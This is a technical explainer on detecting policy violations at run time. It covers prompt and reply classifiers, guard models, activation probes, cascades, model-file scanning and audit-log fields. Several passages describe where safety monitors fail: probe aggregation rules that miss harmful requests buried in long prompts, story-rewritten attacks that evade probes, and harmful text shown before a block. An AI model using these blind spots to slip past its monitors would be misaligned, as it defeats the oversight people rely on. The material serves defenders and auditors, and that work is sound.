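# Inspecting Prompts, Outputs and Model Files at Run Time to Detect Policy Violations

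## What is inspected while a model runs, and what record does it leave?

Run-time inspection means examining an AI model's inputs, outputs, internal activity and files while the model is in use, to find policy violations. A policy here means the written rules on what users, models or files may not do in a given deployment. For example, it may forbid help with building weapons or customer records in outgoing mail. Detectors do the inspecting, and they range from a list of forbidden patterns to a second language model. When a detector finds something suspicious, it records a flag, which is a judgement that an item may violate the policy. The flag may be wrong, and it does not necessarily block the item.

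Most of these inspection methods are older than language models. Online platforms already scored comments for toxicity, companies used data-loss prevention software to look for confidential material on its way out, and malware scanners searched files for hostile code. Microsoft now applies tools from these traditions to the same prompts and replies, with separate products for filtering content, detecting attacks and classifying sensitive data. The research firm Gartner calls this combination "AI runtime inspection and enforcement". Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* lists it among the technologies a company should buy, and *Understanding the AI trust, risk and security management market* (2025) treats runtime enforcement as a market segment. Gartner's category is for buyers and provides no evidence about how well the products work.

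### One request, point by point

Suppose an analyst asks her company's assistant to find the renewal terms in a supplier's contract and email a summary to the finance team. This request passes through five inspection points, which are places where a detector examines content. None of the products below covers all five, so the example combines features of several.

Inspection starts with the prompt. DefenseClaw, a Cisco gateway between a company's users and the model provider, checks the text before forwarding it. Depending on its settings, it applies fixed patterns, a guard model (a language model trained or instructed to judge whether text violates a policy), or both. A policy file then determines whether the merged result leads to an allow, alert or block action. The audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistant includes a true-or-false field for each prompt, JailbreakDetected, which records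 whether an attempt to make the model drop its safeguards was detected.

Next the assistant fetches the contract, which someone outside the company wrote. A document can contain hidden instructions that the model may follow as though the analyst had typed them, which is called indirect prompt injection. To flag this, Microsoft records a second field, XPIADetected, for each file or email that Copilot opened, along with the details of any policy that restricted access. Because this field applies to the document, anyone who combines the two fields when counting flags per account will wrongly attribute the supplier's attack to the analyst.

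As the model processes its input, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe reduces a prompt's activations to one score, and a score above a chosen threshold can trigger a countermeasure. The team's findings informed probes that Google runs in the public versions of Gemini. Normally only whoever runs the model can inspect activations, because a gateway like Cisco's receives only text.

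Once the model writes its summary, some detectors read that output alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on guarding against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, instead describes an exchange classifier, a guard model that judges an output together with its prompt. It assesses the prompt first and then the reply, in batches of tokens (word fragments) as they appear. In the production system, this classifier is part of a cascade. A probe, which needs less compute, screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious exchanges, about 5.5%, to the classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. One reply can therefore have three scores (the probe's, the classifier's and the combined one), so a record with a single score field needs a note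 of which one it holds.

Last, the assistant proposes a tool call, here to the mail program, with a recipient and a text. Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building on models, can scan both the call and the tool's response. These two checks are still in preview and exist only for agents, meaning models that act through tools. A guardrail (a named set of checks) assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence detection set for user input and output but nothing set for tools. No detector checks that agent's tool calls for violent content, so a lack of flags there would show only that nothing was inspected.

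The checks above assume the model is already in memory, but its files can also be inspected when they are loaded, a step that doesn't involve the analyst's request. A model artefact is any file needed to run the model: the weights, the configuration, the tokeniser, the chat template, an adapter or the loading code. Loading a malicious artefact can run an attacker's program on the server. A static scan examines the file without loading or running it. A behavioural scan loads or runs the model under observation and judges what it does to the computer. MODELSHIELD, the behavioural scanner in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), scanned 145,000 models on three public platforms and detected 41 malicious ones on Hugging Face, with a median analysis time of 12.3 seconds per model. A company might scan a file once and then use it to answer a million requests. A digest links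 the scan to those requests. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes.

### What a flag record contains

Microsoft's developer documentation gives an example of a flag record. The target is the input to a language model, the detector is Azure Content Safety, and the finding is high-severity hate speech with a score of 0.95. The decision changes from allow to deny, with the reason "Blocked by policy".

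An investigator reading such a record months later would want more information than that. Three published formats supply different parts of it: the event format of Cisco's gateway, the fields in Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailDetails* and *Interface GuardrailFinding*, and Docker's audit records. Docker's software runs agents in sandboxes and controls which network addresses, files and tools they can reach.

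| Field | Cisco | Microsoft | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | yes | from the surrounding trace | yes |
| Account | who caused the action | optional user details | user name and e-mail |
| Session | session and agent IDs | optional conversation ID | sandbox and software-session IDs |
| Policy version | hash of the policy in force | version string | policy ID only |
| Detector version | version of the gateway software | version of the detector | version of the Docker component |
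| Score | severity level only | 0 to 1, plus severity level | none |
| Threshold | none | none | none |
| Action taken | allow, warn or block | the decision | the decision and the enforcement mode |
| Model file digest | none (model name only) | none | none |

Without the threshold, a reader cannot tell whether an item that scored 0.95 barely exceeded it or exceeded it by a wide margin. Cisco's gateway takes its thresholds from policy data, so the hash can be used to find them if the company has archived every version of that data. The name of a setting is a poor substitute for the threshold. In Foundry, the "Low" setting flags everything from low severity upward, so it produces the most flags, yet Microsoft labels it the least restrictive on the same page.

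The records also lack a digest of the model file. If a scanner flags a file in June, nobody can tell from these records alone which requests it served in May. The model's name is not enough to identify the file, because the files behind a name can change.

The policy version identifies only a settings file, which somebody had to translate from the written rules. If the written rules change and nobody updates the file, the version stays the same.

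Formats also differ in whether they keep the text of prompts and outputs. Docker records only metadata. Microsoft's developer kit stores the text if the developer opts in. According to TechInformed's *Microsoft playbook makes AI incident response a telemetry problem*, Copilot's audit logs leave out the full prompts and replies, which investigators must fetch with separate tools. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* explains that Model Armor, a filtering service, logs the prompt and the response with the evaluation result once an operator turns logging on. A customer can also attach its own correlation ID to the check on a prompt and the check on its reply, so that an analyst can later join the two records.

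### Why the versions matter

Nobody can compare last year's flags with this year's without knowing which versions of the policy and the detector produced them. Cisco requires every event to carry the version of the record format, but leaves the policy hash and the version of the software that made the judgement optional. Microsoft also makes the policy and detector versions optional.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed that scores from the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, had changed over time. A standard research collection of about 100,000 prompts came with scores from before September 2020. In February 2023 they rescored the same prompts and applied the same cut-off of 0.5. The number of prompts counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%,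 which does not match its own counts). Another 232 prompts changed from harmless to toxic. The provider had said that scores might change without notice.

That scorer is no longer used, but newer detectors raise the same difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues report the share of production queries that each of four successive systems refused: 0.073%, 0.038%, 0.036% and 0.050%. If a security team plotted these rates as one line, misuse would appear to fall by half and then rise by more than a third, but the changes of detector alone could explain both movements.

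The same paper also compares its 0.05% with 0.38% for an earlier system, but the two figures have different units. The 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is the increase in refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Because one conversation can contain many queries, the ratio of the two figures does not measure how much less the newer system refuses, though it may well refuse less.

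For benchmarks that run over years, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring a fixed control set of texts at intervals. If its scores change, everything else needs rescoring too. An organisation could do the same with its flags if it had kept the text.

### Recording and blocking

Under enforcement, a flag stops or alters something, while under monitoring it only leaves a record. The same detector can do either. In Cisco's *Actions matrix*, a critical-severity finding leads to a block in "action" mode and a log entry in "observe" mode. Foundry offers "annotate" and "annotate and block", but only the second is available for agents. Operators can also enforce more strictly at some inspection points than at others. Cisco's sample settings block a prompt with a high-severity finding but only warn about a reply with one, on the grounds that cutting off a reply halfway is worse for the user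 than refusing at the start. The number of blocks therefore depends as much on these settings as on anyone's conduct.

A recorded decision to deny a request does not always mean that the request was blocked. A sample record in Docker's documentation has the decision DENY and is wrongly captioned as a request that a deny rule blocked. The record's enforcement mode is "audit", in which, by Docker's own definition, the software records the decision without enforcing the policy, so the connection would have gone through.

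A shadow deployment runs a detector on live traffic without blocking anything, usually as a rehearsal for enforcement. Cisco suggests that customers start this way and describes its log-only set of rules as good for first-week pilots. Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure by running their system in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They call it "the proportion of queries refused", but a shadow deployment refuses nothing, so the figure is best read as the share that the system would have refused. Enforcement might well produce a different figure, because users who are refused may rephrase and try again, and each attempt adds to the count.

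### What the counts mean

A violation is an item that actually breaks the policy, which someone has to decide by reading it against the rules. Given this definition, four counts are enough to define every rate people quote about detectors. The numbers here are invented.

| | Real violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,890 | 9,900 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

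The base rate is the share of all items that are real violations, here 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The flag rate is the share of all items that the detector flags, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 60 in 9,950, or about 0.6%. The miss rate is the share of real violations that it does not flag, 10 in 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, 40 in 100, or 40%.

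The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags, while precision is the share of its flags that are correct. People often confuse the two because both concern false alarms. The detector in the table flags fewer than one harmless item in a hundred, yet 60 of its 100 flags are wrong. People also confuse the false positive rate with the flag rate, which is the share of all items flagged. Cunningham and colleagues refer to lower refusal rates and lower false positive rates almost interchangeably, which does little harm where real violations are very rare but would mislead where they are common.

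An organisation's own log records only one number from the top row, the 100 flags. Reviewers have to sort those flags into the 40 and the 60, and someone has to search the 9,900 unflagged items to find the 10 misses. Developers avoid this work by testing on text that is already labelled. Kramár and colleagues assembled separate sets of attacks and harmless requests, then chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of false positives and misses, giving the most weight to false positives on ordinary harmless traffic. A different weighting would have produced a different threshold, and so a different number of flags from the same users.

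## How do classifiers judge prompts and outputs?

Text detectors range from a list of patterns, which needs almost no computing power, to a large language model that can need nearly as much per request as the model it checks. Methods that use more computing power generally handle meaning and context better. The methods also differ in what an organisation must redo when its policy changes.

### Patterns and fingerprints

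A pattern rule searches text for a fixed form, such as sixteen digits that pass the checksum used on payment cards. It returns either nothing or a match, usually with the rule's name and the match's starting position. It doesn't produce a score, so there is no threshold to record.

Hash matching does the same for whole items. The detector computes a hash of an uploaded file and looks it up in a list of hashes of known forbidden files. An ordinary hash finds only exact copies, so platforms that search for known abuse images use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture.

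When the policy changes, someone edits the list, and the new rule applies from the next request. Rescoring stored text with the new list also takes little compute. But many rules cover text that has no fixed form. Nobody can write a pattern for "do not give individual legal advice", and the payment-card rule will flag a dummy number in a software manual as readily as a customer's real one.

### Classifiers that learn from labels

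A small fine-tuned classifier scores a passage in each of a few categories, such as hate or self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the company trains the classifiers behind its Moderation API. People collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a written policy, and the classifier learns to distinguish the two groups. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so a clause that no example illustrates is unlikely to affect the scores, and reviewers can see only the broad category of a flag, not which clause it falls under.

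When the policy changes, the classifier needs new labels and retraining, which takes time and money. But running the finished classifier is fast and takes little compute, and it can be the most accurate option. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform its newer models that read the policy directly.

### Guard models with built-in categories

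Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, set the pattern for open guard models, whose weights anyone can download. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes Llama Guard as treating moderation as an instruction-following task. The model receives a conversation and a list of risk categories, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the categories that apply. WildGuard, a later model, also reports whether the reply was a refusal. This is useful because, as *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) notes, a refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same prompt and need opposite labels.

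Software then has to convert the guard's text output into a flag, and the conversion rule affects how many flags are logged. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen (2025) has a middle verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. *AdaGuard* (2026) and *RePolicy* (2026), which tested it against other guards, both counted controversial items as violations. A company that counted only "unsafe" items would log fewer flags from the same model on the same traffic. *RePolicy* also read only the field that holds the verdict, since a guard's explanation may contain the word "unsafe" when its verdict is "safe".

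These guards adapt poorly to a new policy because they learn their categories in training. According to *TRACE* (2026), Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labelled prompts and replies. When *AdaGuard* supplied Qwen3Guard-Gen with a different policy as context, the model kept using its own categories. Llama Guard 4 (2025) lets an operator change the categories through a setting in the prompt template. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used this setting to replace Meta's list with the rules of the social network Bluesky. This requires no retraining, but Meta trained the model on the original list, so an operator would want to test the new list before relying on the model's flags.

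The better guards score similarly on public test sets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared four of them by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of violations caught, and all four scored between 82.75 and 84.91. The paper also found that Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but had a lower F1 score than the paper's own model on two sets of prompts. A detector can put texts in nearly the right order and still have its cut-off in the wrong place for a particular kind of traffic. An operator can move the cut-off only if the detector provides its underlying score rather than just the word "unsafe".

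### Guard models that read the policy

Some newer guards read a written policy along with the content they judge. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presented one that lets users write their own rules and choose between a quick verdict and one with an explanation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard followed in October 2025 and Mistral's Shieldstral in August 2026. When someone edits the policy, the guard applies the new wording to the next item.

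Classifiers vary a good deal in what they return. The guard in *LPG* (2026) first identifies what the user wants, then picks the relevant rules from a numbered list, and ends with a string such as "unsafe, policy 3". *SingGuard* (2026) accepts only the names of rules in the supplied policy as answers. Both give a reviewer a rule to check the flag against, which a small classifier cannot do.

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a different method, in which each request has an instruction, one yes-or-no question and the content. The model produces a single token, and software converts the relative strength of "yes" and "no" into a score from 0 to 1. This is quick for one rule, but more rules require more computation. To apply Bluesky's policy, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* had to run Shieldstral ten times on every post, once for each type of harm, and keep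 the highest score above 0.5.

Input length is another constraint. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0*, the documentation published with the weights, recommends keeping inputs within the 32,000-token length used in training, although the model can in theory accept eight times as much. An operator with longer conversations has to shorten them or accept verdicts at untested lengths.

| Open guard | Developer | Parameters | Returns | Policy |
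|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Meta | 12 billion | safe or unsafe, with categories | built in, replaceable through the prompt |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (2025) | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | safe, controversial or unsafe | built in |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (2026) | Astroware AI | 0.8 billion | a probability at each token of the reply | built in |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | a verdict with its reasoning | read at run time |
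| Shieldstral 1.0 (2026) | Mistral | 3 billion | a score for one question | read at run time |

Policies that are easy to edit make record-keeping harder. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request carry its own list of active categories and its own sensitivity threshold, so the same model can apply different policies to two requests made a second apart. A log that stores only the model's version will not show this difference. The model's written reasoning is also less reliable as evidence than it appears. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

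### A general model as judge

An operator can also use a general-purpose model as a judge, without special training, by putting the policy in its prompt. The model receives the policy, the conversation and perhaps some worked examples, and returns its judgment in whatever form the prompt specifies, from one word to a verdict with reasons. The operator can change the policy by editing the prompt. Like the Perspective API, the judge can change without notice if the provider updates the underlying model.

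OpenAI's tests give some idea of what specialised training adds. The company gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was correct on 46.3% of items, against 32.5% for the general model it was made from. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, with no special training for the task, reached 43.2%. Because one error fails the whole item, accuracy on each policy is higher than these percentages. OpenAI does not give the number of policies per item, but with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would score about 48%. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries, the general model scored slightly higher than the specialised one, with an F1 score of 81.0% against 79.3%.

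A strong general model can judge about as well as a specialised guard, and the main argument against using one is cost. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens across 1,000 exchanges sampled from Claude.ai. The guarded model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic then charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so an average exchange cost about 6.7 cents. A judge built on the same model has to read all 19,930 tokens, which adds 6.0 cents, or 89%. If the judge also writes out its reasoning, at about 480 tokens per exchange, the total is roughly twice the cost of the exchange alone.

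A smaller model lowers this cost. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which cost $0.80 per million input tokens. The same calculation gives an added cost of 1.6 cents, or just under 24%, which agrees with the 23.7% overhead they report. About 97% of the classifiers' cost comes from reading the input, because people paste in far more text than they get back. An application with short prompts and long replies would have a different overhead. The figure is also based on list prices rather than measured computation.

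### How Anthropic builds a classifier from a written constitution

Like the policy-reading guards, Constitutional Classifiers start with a written policy, but the developers use it to produce training data. The finished input classifier receives only a short description of its task, and most of the policy's influence comes through the trained weights.

The written policy, or constitution, lists what the classifier should catch and what it should let through. In the published example, the harmful part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless part includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap works, and everyday requests, such as gardening advice. It also includes wrongdoing unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, which Anthropic did not train these classifiers to detect. Sharma and colleagues found that including examples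 from the harmless list in training improved resistance to attack by more than 40%.

Next, Anthropic generates the examples with a "helpful-only" language model, one not trained to refuse. The model writes requests in every category of the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals. The team creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the remaining ones and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, then adds harmless text from contractors.

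Fine-tuning then turns a language model into two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. The input classifier answers a question about the prompt by predicting the next word. The output classifier has an extra layer that gives a score at every token. Predicting a word was more accurate for both, but Anthropic chose the extra layer for replies because it made streaming text simpler to judge. Starting from a version of Haiku that had already been through safety training produced a worse classifier than starting from the raw pretrained version, probably because the safety-trained model still applied the broader definition of harm from that training.

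Finally, the team tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks without exceeding set limits on false alarms. They measured false alarms on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. On WildChat conversations with several turns, for example, the system's refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. The thresholds therefore depend on the harmless text that the developer chose for the test, and they may work poorly for a company whose ordinary traffic looks different, such as a chemicals supplier.

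When the policy changes, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples, retrains the classifiers and sets their thresholds again. This is more work than editing a prompt, but it avoids the hand-labelling that a traditional classifier needs.

### What an output loses without its prompt

The 2025 system judged the prompt and the reply separately. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced this with the exchange classifier, because whether a reply breaks a policy often depends on what the user asked. "Yes, twice that amount is fine" may be sound advice about watering a plant or dangerous advice about a medicine. A classifier that receives only the reply has to give both cases the same score, so it will get one of them wrong at any threshold. More training cannot fix this, because the classifier still does not receive the prompt. Judging the prompt separately does not fully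 solve the problem either, since the prompt and the reply can each look harmless when the combination is not.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran the input classifier on the whole exchange, which required no new training method. The total computing cost of the classifiers rose by 50% because a Haiku-sized model now also judged the replies, where the older system had used a smaller one. Professional attackers found serious weaknesses about half as often as with the older system.

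A guard that sees the prompt can learn to judge it and largely ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues found this fault in their guard at Astroware AI, a start-up. When they tested it with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. A guard with this fault would flag refusals along with harmful answers, so a count of its "unsafe replies" would be a count of suspicious prompts. Only 3,122 of the 144,721 unsafe replies in the training data contained any safe text before the harmful part, so the guard could nearly always predict the right label from the prompt alone. The team made 106,043 further examples, many of which turn harmful partway through, trained a second version on them and averaged the two models' weights. On six test sets, the F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6, with 38% fewer false positives. These are the developers'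 own results, but the paired test is simple enough for any buyer of an exchange classifier to repeat.

### Judging a reply while the model writes it

Most chat services show a reply as the model produces it. A guard that checks only the finished reply is too late to stop the user from reading it, unless the service holds the text back and makes the user wait. The 2025 output classifier therefore gave a new score after every token. The exchange classifier works in batches, so it makes fewer judgements, but more text can appear between them.

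The opening of a reply is often ambiguous, since a sentence about how a poison works may lead into a safety notice or a recipe. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict from each partial reply whether the complete one would be harmful. Lenin and colleagues instead marked the point in each training example where the harm begins and labelled everything before it safe. The first approach should tend to stop a reply earlier, on suspicion, and the second only once harmful text appears. HaloGuard 2.0 flags a reply if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, and later low scores do not cancel the flag.

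An output classifier can correctly block a reply but do so after the user has already seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues examined about 10,000 replies to attack prompts. When the output classifier blocked a reply, they cut it off where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts, the text the user would already have seen was harmful by itself. A log would list all 117 as blocked. To find them, a reviewer needs to know where in the reply the block occurred, so the log should record the token position as well as the score.

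### What a cascade costs

Most traffic is harmless, so running an expensive classifier on all of it is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues first cut the cost with a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The first costs about a third as much as the second and checks everything. About 10% of exchanges then go on to the second. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.433 units.

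The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. They probably did the same calculation, so the match confirms the arithmetic more than anyone's actual costs. If suspicious exchanges run longer than average, the second stage will cost more than the remaining 0.1.

By this calculation, the cascade uses 2.3 times less compute than running the second classifier on everything. The paper reports a 5.4-fold saving because it compares the cascade with the earlier exchange classifier, so its figure also includes the gain from newer models and more efficient software. It reports a threefold saving from the updated second-stage classifier alone. The reported factors do not multiply out exactly, since 3 times 2.3 is nearly 7 rather than 5.4. Adding a cascade to an existing classifier should give a saving closer to 2.3-fold than 5.4-fold.

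The formula also shows that the saving could never exceed threefold, because the first stage would use a third of a unit of compute even if no exchange went on to the second. To save more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute. The final system uses the probe, which adds almost none because the guarded model has already computed the activations. If the probe's compute is counted as zero and 5.5% of exchanges go on to the second stage, the average is 0.055 units per exchange, about an eighth of 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction, and a total reduction of about 40-fold from the single exchange classifier.

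| System | Classifier cost (2025-style pair = 100) | Saving against the single exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.5-fold |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | none |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5.4-fold |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | about 40-fold |

The compute figures in the table are relative to the older classifiers, while the 23.7% is relative to the model they guarded. Multiplying 23.7% by 3.5% gives an overhead of about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate because the guarded models and some of the classifiers changed in between, but it is close to the roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Quoted figures can also describe different systems. The conference version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues calls the 5.4-fold system "production-grade"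 and presents the probes as an exploration.

A cascade saves money by letting the first stage raise many false alarms, since a flag only sends the exchange to the second stage for a closer look and the user never notices. The first stage must miss very few violations, however, because the second checks only the exchanges that the first flags. If the first stage catches 95% of violations and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks its own testers had collected.

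OpenAI also uses a cascade. In areas such as biology and self-harm, a small classifier picks out content on the topic, and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges it against a detailed policy. First-stage flags in such a system mark conversations about biology, most of them presumably innocent, whereas those in Anthropic's mark exchanges that look like attacks, so the numbers of flags are not comparable. OpenAI says safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing in some recent launches. To keep replies fast, the company sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in parallel and intervenes afterwards, so a flag may be timestamped after the user has read the text.

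## What can a model's internal activations reveal about a request?

A probe reads a model's activations, which are a separate list of numbers for each token at each layer. A model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer produces about 188,000 numbers for each token. No single number has an obvious meaning, but together they depend on the token and everything before it, so the word "exploit" produces different activations in a question about hacking than in one about mining rights.

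To train a probe, developers run prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, collect the activations and teach the probe to use them to tell the two groups apart. A high score means that a prompt's activations resemble those of the harmful training examples. The score does not measure the user's intent, so a security engineer and a thief who type the same words get the same score.

### Why a linear probe costs almost nothing

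The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are a token's activations, w₁ to w_d are weights, and b is a constant. The result z is called a logit. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct label.

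The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, and the model has already computed the activations to answer the user. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading all the layers of a 46-layer model like the one above needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many, because it has to compute its own activations from the text.

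### From token scores to one verdict

This formula scores each token, but an operator needs one verdict per prompt. The most obvious rule is to take the mean of the token scores.

An exponential moving average updates a running value at each token in order. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the running value is half the current token's score plus half the previous value, and the overall score is the highest value reached. With attention weighting, the probe also learns how much each token should count. If token j has score s_j and weight a_j, the overall score is Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j. A sliding-window mean averages the token scores in every window of a fixed number of consecutive tokens, and the overall score is the highest average.

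Google DeepMind's MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads. It takes the maximum, or highest token score, for each head and adds the results.

Suppose that harmless tokens score −2, harmful tokens score 6, and any verdict above 0 is a flag. The same 20-token harmful passage appears at the end of a 50-token prompt and in the middle of a 10,000-token prompt. The mean for the long prompt is

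(9,980 × −2 + 20 × 6) / 10,000 = −1.98,

which is almost the same as for a text with no harmful passage at all. The maximum is still 6. The last column of the table shows a harmless 10,000-token prompt in which one stray token scores 5. For attention weighting, the example assumes that harmful and stray tokens count 150 times as much as the others.

| Rule | Short prompt with the passage | Long prompt with the passage | Long harmless prompt with a stray token |
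|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | −1.98 | −2.0 |
| Attention weighting | 5.9 | −0.15 | −1.9 |
| Moving average, then highest value | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Ten-token window, then highest average | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.3 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Attention weighting misses the passage in the long prompt because harmless tokens outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, and a weight of 150 is too small to offset that. The maximum catches the passage but also flags the stray token. Only the window classifies all three prompts correctly, though it too could fail with different numbers.

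Longer texts are more likely to contain a token with a stray high score. If one token in a million had such a score, a 100-token prompt would have a 0.01% chance of containing one, and a 900,000-token prompt a 59% chance. A probe that uses the maximum token score can therefore seem very accurate on short prompts but flag most long ones.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues studied prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to classify because legitimate security work involves much of the same vocabulary and many of the same questions. Their probes use only the prompt's activations, taken from one layer halfway through the model. Most of the probes pass these activations through a small two-layer network before scoring them, so they are not strictly linear.

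The team reports training on 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It also trained on harmless security questions, which it calls hard negatives, but does not report their number separately. It trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points, then used a validation set of short attacks and ordinary harmless prompts to choose which run to keep and where to set the threshold.

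The training, validation and test sets shared no prompts, and the team deliberately made the test set different from the other two. For example, its ordinary harmless prompts were about coding, unlike those in the validation set. Only the test set had long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly program code. To make the long attacks, the team inserted a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

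The table compares the probes with three Gemini models prompted to detect attacks. The false positive columns cover ordinary harmless prompts, and the miss columns cover attacks.

| Detector | False positives, short | False positives, long | Misses, short | Misses, long | Misses, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
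| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% |
| Sliding-window attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% |
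| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% |

These results follow the pattern of the invented example. The mean missed nearly every long attack, and attention weighting missed seven in eight. MultiMax missed almost none but flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed the problem but took 22 times the resources. The team chose the sliding-window probe for further experiments. It applies attention weighting within ten-token windows, and it handled long prompts after training only on short ones.

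The selected probe raised false alarms on 6.71% of short hard negatives, compared with 14.09% for Flash. Flash was better at recognising attacks that developed over several turns, and it missed 21% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while the probe missed 42%.

Some of these percentages come from small samples. The paper lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but its appendix reports that the team removed 1,711 of the original 2,147 because they matched training prompts. Nearly all the published miss rates on long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, in which one more miss would raise the rate by 0.4 percentage points. The gap between 99% and 3% is far too large for the sample size to matter, but the gap between 3% and 6% represents only about seven prompts.

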